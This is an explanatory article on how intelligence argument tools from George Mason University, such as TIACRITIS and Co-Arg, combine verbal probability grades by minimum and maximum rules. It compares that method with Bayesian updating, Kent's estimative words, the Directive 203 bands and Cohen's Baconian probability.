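# Symbolic probabilities in intelligence argument tools: what word scales can and cannot represent, compared with Bayesian updating

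## What does an analyst's argument consist of, and what does Bayesian updating ask of it?

A symbolic probability is a probability expressed as a word on an ordered scale, such as "likely" or "very likely", and combined with others by rules for the words instead of arithmetic. Each word is called a grade. Intelligence analysts usually state their conclusions in probability words, and some software combines these words. The analyst breaks a question into parts and grades each part, and the program works out a grade for the whole. The main numerical alternative is Bayesian updating, in which the analyst starts with a probability and revises it by a fixed formula as evidence arrives.

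Much of this software comes from George Mason University, where Gheorghe Tecuci, David Schum, Dorin Marcu and Mihai Boicu built a series of argument tools. *Intelligence Analysis*, the textbook for their program Disciple-CD, defines the vocabulary the tools share.

### From a question to a tree

An analyst might ask whether a certain religious sect has chemical weapons. Such cases are rare, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo carried out ten chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, according to the National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024), and parts of its activity remain poorly understood.

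A hypothesis is a statement that the analyst is trying to prove or disprove, in this case "the sect has chemical weapons". It always has at least one rival, its denial. Analysts can seldom observe directly which of them is true, so they usually split the hypothesis into sub-hypotheses that are easier to check: the sect has someone who knows how to make the weapons, it has the ingredients, and it has somewhere to do the work. Choosing these sub-hypotheses requires judgement. These three would show only that the sect could make chemical weapons, not that it has them, and they would miss a sect that had bought its weapons ready-made.

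The textbook defines evidence as "any observable sign, indicator, or datum we believe is relevant" to deciding on a hypothesis. Suppose an informant reports that the sect has recruited a chemist. The recruitment is an event, E, and the textbook writes the informant's report of it as E*. The report doesn't establish that the recruitment happened, because the informant may be lying or mistaken. The credibility of an item of evidence ("believability" in much of the George Mason work) is the probability that it is true. With a human source, this depends on whether the person had access to the matter and understood it, and on whether the person is truthful, objective and a good observer. With a recording or an object, the main worry is authenticity.

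Even if the recruitment took place, several steps separate it from the hypothesis. The sect may have hired the chemist to make fertiliser rather than poison gas. If it tried to make gas, it may have failed, and if it succeeded, it may since have destroyed the gas. So there are four doubts about a single report, one about the source and three about what the event means. In the George Mason tools, relevance is how probable the hypothesis is if the item of evidence is true. Inferential force is how strongly the item supports the hypothesis, given both its relevance and its credibility.

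The textbook works through a larger case in which a newspaper reports that a canister of caesium-137, a radioactive material, has gone missing from a company in Maryland, and an analyst fears a "dirty bomb" in Washington. The fear depends on five steps: the canister really is missing, someone stole it, the thief belonged to a terrorist organisation, the organisation will build a bomb with it, and the bomb will go off in the Washington area. Each step has alternatives. For example, the reporter may be wrong, the staff may have misplaced the canister or used it in a project, or a competitor or an employee may have taken it.

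To test the first step, the analyst works out what must be true if the canister is missing: it was in the warehouse, it is not there now, and nobody checked it out. The analyst can then ask about each condition. The answer from Ralph, the warehouse supervisor, splits into four items of evidence, including a remark that someone seems to have forced the lock. The result is a tree with the hypothesis at the top, sub-hypotheses as branches and reports as leaves. Disciple-CD carries grades from the leaves to the top.

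Analysts can draw different trees from the same report. A colleague may insist on an extra step, or reason from the report to the opposite conclusion. The textbook's reason for drawing the tree anyway is that other people can then see the steps and challenge them.

### Wigmore's charts

John Henry Wigmore (1863–1943), an American scholar of the law of evidence, published a method for charting legal proof in 1913. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum 2013, originally from 1999) describes how it works. The lawyer first writes a numbered "key list" of every proposition in the case, from the testimony up to the charge, and then draws a chart in which the numbers are nodes and lines run upward from the evidence to whatever it supports. Symbols on the lines show how strong each link is. One of Wigmore's charts concerns whether Moses Young died of poison that Oliver Hatchett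 had allegedly given him.

The symbols stand for words. Wigmore understood that the links were probabilistic, but, as Schum points out, he could state their strength only in words. He offered no rule for combining the strengths on a chart into a verdict on the conclusion, but the George Mason tools do.

Wigmore's lawyers also had a legal list of what a prosecutor must prove. For first-degree murder, the prosecutor must show that someone killed the victim, that the killer was the defendant, that the defendant intended the death, and that the intention came before the act. Schum knows of no other field with such a list. Analysts have no statute that defines what must be true for a sect to have chemical weapons, so the top of their argument tree is as open to dispute as the bottom.

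Charts of this kind can grow very large. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence about Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted of murder in 1921. By their count, 164 items bore directly on something the prosecution had to prove, and the other 231 were ancillary, meaning they concerned the strength of other evidence. Wigmore intended the method for judges, but they seem never to have relied on it. Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) record that the intelligence community took an interest in the 1980s, and that the legal scholars Terence Anderson and William Twining, with Schum, later reworked and simplified the charts.

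### Updating with numbers

Schum used Bayes' rule in most of his own studies of evidence to measure the strength of a link with numbers. The rule is based on conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. P(A | B) can be very different from P(B | A). For example, nearly every sect that makes chemical weapons will have a chemist, but few sects with a chemist will make chemical weapons.

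The probability that a hypothesis H and an event E are both true equals P(H) × P(E | H). It also equals P(E) × P(H | E). Setting the two products equal gives P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The same equation holds for not-H, and dividing one by the other removes P(E), which leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after considering the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before considering it, calculated from the prior probability of the hypothesis, or base rate. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however reliable the evidence is.

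To illustrate an update with invented figures, suppose that one in ten sects of the relevant kind has chemical weapons, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90 percent of sects with such weapons have recruited a chemist, compared with 10 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio of the recruitment is 9, so the new odds are 9 to 9 and the probability rises from 10 to 50 percent.

That assumes the analyst knows about the recruitment, when all that has come in is the informant's report. Let the informant report a recruitment 70 percent of the time when there has been one and 10 percent of the time when there has not, whether or not the sect is armed. Then the report has two ways of arising under each hypothesis:

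P(E* | H) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

P(E* | not-H) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16

The likelihood ratio of the report is 4, less than half that of the event. The odds that the sect is armed become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 sects, 100 are armed and 64 of those produce a report, while 900 are unarmed and 144 of those produce one. Armed sects therefore account for 64 of the 208 reports, or about 31 percent.

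Schum spent years varying the inputs to such ratios and found that large changes sometimes made little difference and tiny ones a drastic difference. In the sect example, if the informant catches 90 percent of real recruitments instead of 70, the ratio rises only from 4 to about 4.6. If instead the rate of false reports falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the ratio doubles to about 8. A Bayesian analysis therefore uses two numbers to describe an informant's credibility, and the false-report rate can matter more than the detection rate.

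Bayesian updating requires a prior, which is a weak point in practice. Jackisch (2026) writes in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* that intelligence analysts often give base rates too little weight. Every link also needs two conditional probabilities, one for each state of the thing above it. The four-link chain from the informant to the weapons therefore takes eight of them plus the prior, even if each step depends only on its neighbour. In Disciple-CD, the analyst attaches an item of evidence to a hypothesis with two grades, one for relevance and one for credibility. Relevance in the George Mason sense runs from the evidence up to the hypothesis, as Wigmore's lines do, while a likelihood runs from the hypothesis down to the evidence. Schum mentions that colleagues often chided him for drawing his arrows the "wrong" way.

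A set of probability judgements is coherent if at least one probability function (an assignment of numbers that obeys the laws of probability) agrees with all of them. If an analyst gives 60 percent to "the sect has chemical weapons" and 50 percent to "the sect has chemical or biological weapons", the judgements are incoherent, because the second statement is true whenever the first is and so must be at least as probable.

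### Why agencies write in words

Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, collects the reasons agencies still use words even though there is a formula for numbers. People find words easier and more natural. Canadian analysts who were reluctant to use numbers said that figures were hard to calculate for intelligence questions and would suggest false precision. They also worried that managers could use the figures to score them.

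Analysts can agree on a probability phrase while meaning different odds by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, recalled a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

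Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the data could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and defined five steps between impossibility and certainty: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take about 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10), and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). They used "possible", unmodified, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could state.

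Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that assigning numbers to words gave a bogus precision. They argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning even if the writer chose the word carefully. Kent admitted that they had a point about readers. He also saw that people might multiply the numbers. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent. He called the multiplication ridiculous and ruled that only "likely" should count.

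Kent's chart never became official in his time. The change came after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University (2024) traces how Congress responded with a 2004 law under which intelligence products had to express their uncertainties properly, and how the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 put that into practice in 2007. The version that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed on 2 January 2015 contains the table that US analysts now work under. These are the terms and bands in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), ODNI being the Director's office:

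| Band | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 01-05% | almost no chance | remote |
| 05-20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20-45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45-55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55-80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80-95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95-99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a judgement of exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". The bands range in width from 4 percentage points at the ends of the scale to 25 for "likely" and "unlikely". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of terms within a product. It also separates likelihood from analytic confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

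The bands above come from the text of Directive 203 with its later technical amendments, which cover matters such as training and the office that hears complaints about analysis. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still dated Directive 203 to 2015 and showed no successor. The archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, has a notice that all the policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so a revision is possible.

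A former analyst estimates in The Cipher Brief article *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the table, and proposes four bands instead of seven. The analyst also objects that the table requires distinctions of five percentage points, but it does so only near its extremes.

An analyst can use Kent's chart or the directive's table to choose a word for a probability they already have. Neither includes a rule for combining the grades of a tree's parts into a grade for the whole, and Wigmore's charts also lacked one. Software that supplies such a rule raises three questions: whether its scheme for combining words is coherent, how its answers compare with those of Bayesian updating on the same evidence, and what happens when someone uses a grade such as "very likely" as a number.

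## How does an argument tool calculate with words?

The George Mason tools rank their grades from weakest to strongest and combine them mostly by picking one. When a conclusion needs several things to be true, the program gives it the lowest of their grades. When any one of several things would be enough, the program gives it the highest. Weighing the evidence for a hypothesis against the evidence that it is false takes another rule, which the papers on the tools only partly explain.

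### From Disciple-LTA to Co-Arg

The tools grew out of Disciple, a general-purpose program that an expert can teach by working through examples. In *A Learning and Reasoning System for Intelligence Analysis*, Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues (2005) proposed combining an analyst's experience and creativity with the knowledge and speed of such a program. Their version for analysts, Disciple-LTA, was in use in a US Army War College course by spring 2007, according to the research group's log, the Learning Agents Center's *News*.

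TIACRITIS followed around 2010. The name abbreviates "Teaching Intelligence Analysts Critical Thinking Skills", and the first version offered ready-made exercises. By 2011 analysts could enter their own hypotheses. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues then presented Disciple-CD in *Computational approach and cognitive assistant for evidence-based reasoning in intelligence analysis* (2014). Its textbook, *Intelligence Analysis as Discovery of Evidence, Hypotheses, and Arguments*, came out in 2016. Cogent, which overlapped with Disciple-CD, came out of a project to improve the TIACRITIS interface. The Learning Agents Center's *Projects* page dates that project to 2012–2014.

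In the Co-Arg project, teams used Cogent. George Mason University announced a $7.4 million contract for the project from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Boicu, Marcu and colleagues (2018) describe the process in *Co-Arg*. A team first used a shared workspace, Argupedia, to brainstorm hypotheses and informal arguments and to grade the credibility of the evidence. Each member then built a formal argument alone in Cogent and wrote a report. About 40 percent of the work was joint, and the rest was individual. IARPA was funding three other university teams at the same time, including one at Monash University that built a tool on Bayesian networks.

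Work on tools for analysts appears to have wound down since then. The group's project list has nothing dated after 2019, and its last news entry is from September 2020. The Learning Agents Center's publications page includes a 172-page evaluation report from November 2020 and two papers on intelligence analysis from 2021, but Tecuci's entries for 2023 and 2024 are general pieces about artificial intelligence. Neither the project list nor the publications page includes a newer named tool for analysts.

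The method spread to other uses. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for science classes and two that run without an analyst operating them, one for computer intrusions and one for surveillance alerts, such as a ship that drops off its tracking system. In *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), an analyst shows the system how to make sense of one suspicious alert, and the system learns general rules for similar ones.

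### Two scales

The grades changed over the years. In 2011, *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, attached a numerical interval to each word, with "likely" covering 0.55 to 0.75. The intervals were only examples, and users could change both the words and the numbers. In 2013, *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS*, by Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, used five grades without numbers: no support, likely, very likely, almost certain and certain. Co-Arg had seven grades, again with numerical intervals, which Boicu and colleagues call a refinement of the table in Directive 203.

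| Co-Arg grade (2018) | Band | Where it falls in Directive 203 | Matching TIACRITIS grade (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacking support | 0–50% | "almost no chance" up to the lower half of "roughly even chance" | no support |
| barely likely | 50–55% | upper half of "roughly even chance" | none |
| likely | 55–70% | lower part of "likely" | likely |
| more than likely | 70–80% | upper part of "likely" | none |
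| very likely | 80–95% | "very likely" | very likely |
| almost certain | 95–99% | "almost certain" | almost certain |
| certain | 100% | no equivalent | certain |

Neither scale has grades for how unlikely a hypothesis is. The directive has three terms for things that are less likely than not, and Co-Arg has none, so a 3 percent chance and a 45 percent chance are both "lacking support". In the 2013 scheme, the lowest grade means that the evidence so far gives no reason to believe the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is false, and later evidence may change the grade. To say that something is improbable, an analyst has to give its denial a high grade. The 2011 version was less strict, and its worked case concludes that a theory is "very unlikely", a phrase that neither later scale contains.

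### The procedure

An analyst with a pencil could carry out nearly all of the method:

1. Write down the rival answers to the question. Break each into sub-hypotheses until they are simple enough for evidence to bear on them directly, and note whether the parts must all be true or whether one would do.
2. Attach each item of evidence to the sub-hypothesis it bears on. If the item counts against the sub-hypothesis, file it as support for the negation.
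3. Grade the item's credibility by asking how likely it is that the item is true.
4. Grade its relevance by asking how likely the sub-hypothesis would be if the item were true. An item that reports the very fact in question has a relevance of "certain".
5. Take the lower of the two grades. This is the item's inferential force.
6. Take the highest inferential force among the favouring items. Do the same, separately, for the items that support the negation.
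7. Balance the two results to get a grade for the sub-hypothesis.
8. Move up the tree. Where an argument needs several sub-hypotheses together, take their lowest grade, then compare it with the relevance of the whole argument to the hypothesis above and keep the lower. Where several arguments independently favour a hypothesis, take the highest. Treat the arguments against it in the same way, and balance again.
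9. Compare the rival answers at the top. If one has a higher grade than all the others, choose it. If none does, look for more evidence or new hypotheses.

Step 5 takes the minimum because evidence has to be both believable and relevant. A report from a known liar shouldn't convince anyone, however relevant it would be if true, and neither should a reliable report about something else. Step 6 takes the maximum because one item that is both highly relevant and highly credible is enough to establish a hypothesis, whatever the weaker items add. In the 2013 paper's example, one item gives "almost certain" and another gives "likely", and together they give "almost certain".

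In the 2011 version, the analyst chose how to combine sub-hypotheses, and the options included an average and a weighted sum as well as the minimum and maximum. Averaging makes sense only if the words stand for numbers. The 2013 and later papers use only the minimum and maximum, except that the 2019 paper adds an operator for clues that count for more in combination.

Credibility can have a small tree of its own. In TIACRITIS, the user grades a witness separately on qualities such as access and truthfulness, and the lowest grade becomes the credibility of the testimony. The credibility of an object or recording is the lowest of its grades for authenticity, reliability and accuracy. An honest informant who had no access to the reported events therefore gets a poor grade, which is sensible.

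The program applies the same rule to the people who handle a report. In one example, a case officer, Bob, records a conversation with a foreign informant code-named Wallflower. Husam translates it, and Marsha edits the translation and transmits it to the analyst, Clyde. The credibility of what reaches Clyde is the lowest of five grades, one each for Wallflower, the recording, the translation, the editing and the transmission. If the translation is only "likely" to be right, Clyde's version is at best "likely". If all five grades are "very likely", the result is "very likely" too, and it would be the same with twenty such grades.

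The analyst can also skip the detail and grade a source directly. In the 2011 case of the missing caesium canister, the analyst grades Ralph, the warehouse supervisor, "almost certain". His statement that the canister was registered in the warehouse has a relevance of "certain", so its inferential force is "almost certain". In Co-Arg, several people grade each item. For one report, three team members chose "barely likely", "likely" and "more than likely", and the team's grade was "likely". Boicu and colleagues don't give the rule for combining grades, but taking the middle one would give this result.

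### The Hakka example

The training course for Co-Arg has an example much like the sect with the recruited chemist. Hakka is an apocalyptic sect, and the question is whether it has chemical weapons. (The group had also worked on the real counterpart: Boicu, Tecuci and Marcu (2012), in *Rapid Argumentation Capture from Analysis Reports*, used a report on Aum Shinrikyo to build an assistant for judging whether a terrorist organisation is pursuing weapons of mass destruction.)

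One way to show that Hakka has chemical weapons is to show that it develops them, which requires expertise, production material and funds. The only evidence is a report, E1, that a member of Hakka has a bachelor's degree in chemistry. The source of the report has been accurate in the past.

| Statement | Grades that go in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A member has a chemistry degree | credibility of E1 "very likely", relevance "certain" | very likely |
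| Hakka has the expertise | statement above "very likely", relevance "likely" | likely |
| Hakka has the funds | no evidence; assumed "likely" | likely |
| Hakka has the production material | no grade given | open |
| Hakka develops chemical weapons | lowest of expertise, funds and material | likely, if the material is at least "likely" |
| Hakka has chemical weapons | statement above, and the relevance of developing weapons to having them | likely, if that relevance is at least "likely" |

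The relevance in the second row is only "likely" because a first degree covers the basic chemistry but doesn't prove that the graduate can make a weapon. Boicu and colleagues give "likely (55–70%)" as an example of an answer an analyst might reach about the top hypothesis. They give no grade for the production material, but the answer is the same for any grade from "likely" to "certain". If the grade were "barely likely", the conclusion would also fall to "barely likely".

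Suppose the analyst becomes certain that the source is right about the degree. Expertise stays at "likely" because of the doubt about what a degree proves, so the top grade doesn't change either. If Hakka turns out to have a professional weapons chemist, expertise rises to "almost certain", but the top grade still doesn't change because the funds are only "likely". If the source made the story up, expertise falls to "lacking support", and so does the top hypothesis. The top hypothesis gets the grade of its weakest branch, so an analyst who wants a firmer answer should collect information about the branches with the lowest grades.

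### Weighing evidence on both sides

When some evidence favours a hypothesis and some disfavours it, the analyst goes on to step 7, the balancing step. In the 2013 paper's one example, the favouring evidence makes a hypothesis "almost certain", the disfavouring evidence makes its negation "likely", and TIACRITIS gives the hypothesis an "on balance" rating of "very likely". The 2019 paper describes the step in words, as balancing the combined force of the favouring evidence against that of the disfavouring evidence. None of the four papers from 2011, 2013, 2018 and 2019 prints a table of results for the possible pairs of grades.

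This is a gap for anyone working by hand, because more than one rule fits the example. One possible rule counts each grade's steps up from the bottom of the scale and subtracts. On the 2013 scale, "almost certain" is three steps above "no support" and "likely" is one, which leaves two, or "very likely". Another possible rule lowers the favouring grade by one step whenever there is any weaker evidence on the other side, which also gives "very likely". If "almost certain" met "very likely" instead, subtraction would give "likely", but the one-step rule would still give "very likely".

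On Co-Arg's seven-grade scale, "almost certain" is five steps up and "likely" is two, so subtraction gives three, or "more than likely". This would differ from the 2013 answer only because the designers added grades between the two words. The one-step rule would still give "very likely", so the published example doesn't settle what Co-Arg should return.

The tool also needs a rule for ties. Suppose a second informant reports that Hakka's chemists have failed at much simpler work. The analyst grades the report's credibility as "likely" and its relevance to a lack of expertise as "very likely", so its inferential force is "likely". The favoring evidence now makes Hakka's expertise "likely", and the opposing evidence makes its lack of expertise "likely". Subtraction gives "lacking support" on both sides, which is a possible answer. Lowering each by one step would make both "barely likely", which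 is impossible because Co-Arg's band for "barely likely" is above 50 percent, and a statement and its denial cannot both be that probable.

Balancing can occur at every level of a tree, wherever there are arguments on both sides. A reader can check the program's answer in a minute in a one-sided case like the original Hakka example, but needs the program or its missing table in a contested case.

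### Branches without evidence

Hakka's funds are graded "likely" although nobody has reported anything about them. Boicu and colleagues would call this an assumption, a statement the analyst accepts without supporting evidence, based on knowledge of similar situations and common sense. The analyst picks the grade, and the program treats it like any other. The 2011 paper also uses "assumption" when an analyst grades a source such as Ralph directly, without assessing truthfulness, objectivity and the other factors.

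Analysts usually have to assume something. When a conclusion requires all its branches to be true, one branch with no support leaves the conclusion with no support, so an analyst who has no evidence about funds must either make an assumption or stop. TIACRITIS lets the analyst try several grades for an empty branch and see how each affects the conclusion. With Hakka, assuming that the funds are "certain" instead of "likely" leaves the conclusion unchanged, while assuming "barely likely" lowers it. Co-Arg's training example also attaches a collection requirement to the assumption, which is an instruction to look for information that would confirm or contradict it.

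The final grade doesn't show which branches stand on evidence. "Likely" at the top of the Hakka tree would look the same whether the analyst had bank records or had guessed about the money. To tell the difference, someone has to look at the tree or at the report that Cogent generates from it. In the 2013 paper, Tecuci and colleagues advise the analyst to lower their confidence in a conclusion when part of its tree is empty, but the analyst has to make that adjustment mentally.

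### Why the designers chose words

The first reason is that the minimum and maximum rules require fewer judgements. Tecuci and colleagues argued in 2013 that these rules avoid the very large number of probability assessments needed for a full Bayesian analysis. In Bayesian form, the four-link chain from the informant to the sect's weapons took eight conditional probabilities and a prior. In the George Mason tools, the same chain takes one credibility grade and three relevance grades, not counting the automatic "certain" for a report of the fact itself. However, part of the saving comes from leaving things out, such as how common chemical weapons are among sects and how often the informant would report a recruitment that never happened.

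The designers also doubted that numbers suit the subject, because intelligence questions mostly concern one-off events with no statistics behind them. Courts have used verbal standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt" for centuries, and attempts to attach figures to them have failed. The designers quote the probabilist Glenn Shafer's view that probability is "more about structuring arguments than it is about numbers". The 2019 paper argues that no single account of probability can handle evidence that is incomplete, inconclusive, ambiguous, conflicting and of uneven credibility. The designers therefore combined L. Jonathan Cohen's Baconian probability, an ordinal measure of how far a hypothesis has survived relevant tests, with ideas from fuzzy logic, a theory of vague categories. Both use the minimum and maximum rules.

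Their claim about bias is weaker. In the 2013 paper they argue that known errors in estimating numerical probabilities, such as sticking too close to a first guess, are irrelevant or do not directly apply to TIACRITIS because its users never assess numbers. But an analyst can stick too close to a first impression of "very likely" as easily as to a first guess of 85 percent. Co-Arg then attached percentages to the words, which makes it harder to argue that its users are doing something entirely different from estimating numerical probabilities.

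The case for visible reasoning is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the words. A tree opens each step to challenge. It also records the analysts' evidence and assumptions, so a later inquiry can see what they knew at the time without relying on memory. Cogent also checks the tree for warning signs. In the caesium case, it warns of possible confirmation bias because the hypothesis that someone stole the canister has only favouring arguments, each with only favouring evidence. A tree with numbers instead of words could support the same checks.

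The last reason is that assessments are easy to revise. Tecuci and colleagues cite Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose claims about biological weapons some analysts still believed after others had discredited him. In TIACRITIS, an analyst who loses faith in a source lowers its grades, and the program recalculates every hypothesis that rests on the source's evidence. Someone still has to lower the grades, which Curveball's believers were unwilling to do. How far the conclusion moves depends on the rest of the tree. If a second informant of equal grade had reported the same thing, the maximum rule would leave the hypothesis's grade unchanged when the first was discredited.

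## What does a Baconian probability measure?

The minimum rule in the George Mason tools goes back to the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1923–2006), who held that the word "probability" covers at least two different measures. One is the ordinary numerical kind, which he called Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal. The other kind, which he called Baconian, grades how far a claim has survived attempts to make it fail. It is named after Francis Bacon (1561–1626), who argued, as Schum explains in *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence* (2005), that nobody can justify a hypothesis merely by collecting cases that favour it.

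### Four tests out of six

Cohen started with general claims of the form "all Rs are Ss". *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (Levi 2008), a memoir by a philosopher who had worked on a similar theory, describes how Cohen graded support for such claims. Investigators list the circumstances that might make the claim fail and rank them by importance. The weakest test checks Rs only in normal circumstances. The second test varies the most important circumstance, the third varies the two most important, and so on. A claim that has passed the first i of n tests has support i/n.

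Cohen then applied these grades to particular claims. The Baconian probability that a particular R is an S equals the support for the rule "whenever something is an R, infer that it is an S".

Take the informant who reports that the sect has recruited a chemist. The rule the analyst relies on is "if this informant reports an event, the event took place". An analyst might test it on past reports in this order:

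1. reports on everyday matters
2. reports that the informant stood to gain from
3. reports of things the informant had only heard about
4. reports on technical subjects
5. reports that came through a translator
6. reports from periods when the sect may have suspected the informant and fed them false information

Suppose the rule has passed the first four tests and nobody has run the last two. Its support is 4/6, and so is the Baconian probability that the sect recruited a chemist, given the report.

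The grade 4/6 gives only a position in an order, above 3/6 and below 5/6, and does not mean 67 percent. The gaps between positions need not be equal. The grade also does not depend on how often the informant is right. If the analyst checked another thousand everyday reports and found them all true, a frequency estimate for such reports would become very firm, but the Baconian grade would stay at 4/6, because everyday reports can't show what happens when the sect is suspicious.

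The grade would also be 4/6 if the analyst had run the fifth test and the rule had failed it. A claim keeps the support it earned before its first failure, and Cohen took the claim to hold within the conditions that the earlier tests covered. Someone reading a translated report needs the list of tests as well as the fraction, because a failed fifth test is very different from an untried one.

### Zero, denial and "and"

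On the Pascalian scale, zero means a claim is impossible, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one. A Baconian zero means only that nobody has shown to any degree that the claim is true. Before any report arrives, "the sect recruited a chemist" and "the sect did not recruit a chemist" can both have a Baconian probability of zero.

When two claims are joined by "and", the combined claim gets the lower of their two grades, because it fails as soon as either part fails. If the informant's reports of recruitments have passed four tests on the list and their reports of purchases have passed three, the claim that both kinds of report are true has passed three.

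A claim and its denial also cannot both have a positive grade. If they did, the minimum rule would give a positive grade to their conjunction, which is a contradiction.

Cohen applied these properties to a puzzle from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that probable must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg answered that a person may accept several claims without accepting everything that follows from them together. Cohen argued that no ticket has passed any test that bears on whether it will win, so "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have a Baconian probability of zero, and it is sensible to suspend judgement.

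Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, made a similar argument about courts. In his example, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is 0.501. If a civil court needs only a balance of probability, the organisers should win against A. By the same reasoning, they should win against everyone else in the seats, and could collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid. Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, because it means that a lack of evidence for one side counts in favour of the other. On the Baconian scale, the organisers' claim against A has no support.

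Philosophers still argue about such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats them as a key challenge for anyone who wants to put numbers on legal proof. Schoeman (1987), in *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence*, replied that Cohen's legal paradoxes do not conflict with mathematical probability, except where policy favours other values. The rodeo case seems a good reason not to convict A, but a weaker reason for an analyst to drop numbers, because analysts don't pass verdicts. Someone deciding how many guards to put on the fence would want to know that about half the crowd got in free.

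### Vague statements and uncertain ones

Cohen's theory includes the minimum rule for "and" but not the maximum rule for "or". In a lottery, each ticket has a Baconian probability of zero of winning, yet one of the tickets is certain to win. The Baconian grade for "A or B" can therefore be much higher than the higher of the two separate grades, though never lower. Tecuci and colleagues describe the minimum and maximum rules as common to the Baconian and fuzzy views, but the maximum rule holds exactly only in the fuzzy view.

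Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Things belong to a fuzzy set to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't. A chemist with two years of laboratory work might belong to the set of experienced chemists to degree 0.4 and to the set of young chemists to degree 0.7. Zadeh's rules make this person "experienced and young" to degree 0.4 and "experienced or young" to degree 0.7. In *OR 842*, the syllabus for a graduate course on theories of probability, Schum (2012) counted more than 20,000 publications on fuzzy topics. He also listed a book by the philosopher Susan Haack that disputes whether fuzzy logic extends classical logic.

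Zadeh's degrees deal with vagueness, which is different from uncertainty. "The sect's chemist is experienced" is vague. Two analysts with the chemist's complete employment record could still disagree about it, and a definition of "experienced" would help them but more evidence wouldn't. "The sect's chemist worked at a pesticide plant for six years" is precise, but if the only source is an informant, it is uncertain, and more evidence could settle it.

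Most hypotheses in an argument tree are uncertain rather than vague, or become so once the analyst defines terms such as "chemical weapon". The words used to grade their probability are vague. A probability of 65 percent fits the word "likely" better than one of 56 percent does, and a fuzzy set can describe how well each percentage fits. But the minimum of two degrees of fit measures how well one thing matches two descriptions, not how probable it is that two uncertain claims are both true, since each claim could be false. Schum presents fuzzy logic as the rule for combining verbal strengths that Wigmore never provided. It is such a rule when the facts are known and the words are vague, but the tools apply it where the facts themselves are in doubt.

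### The case for combining theories

The designers' reason for combining theories of probability comes from Schum's earlier work. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Evidence is always incomplete. It is commonly inconclusive, because it fits more than one hypothesis, and often ambiguous, because its meaning is unclear. Large bodies of evidence are usually dissonant, with items pointing in different directions, and sources are never perfectly credible.
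2. No single theory of probability copes well with all five characteristics. The theories compared are the Bayesian one, belief functions (which let an analyst leave some belief uncommitted), Baconian probability and fuzzy probability.
3. Only the Baconian theory grades how many relevant questions remain unanswered.
4. A method for testing hypotheses should therefore combine the theories.

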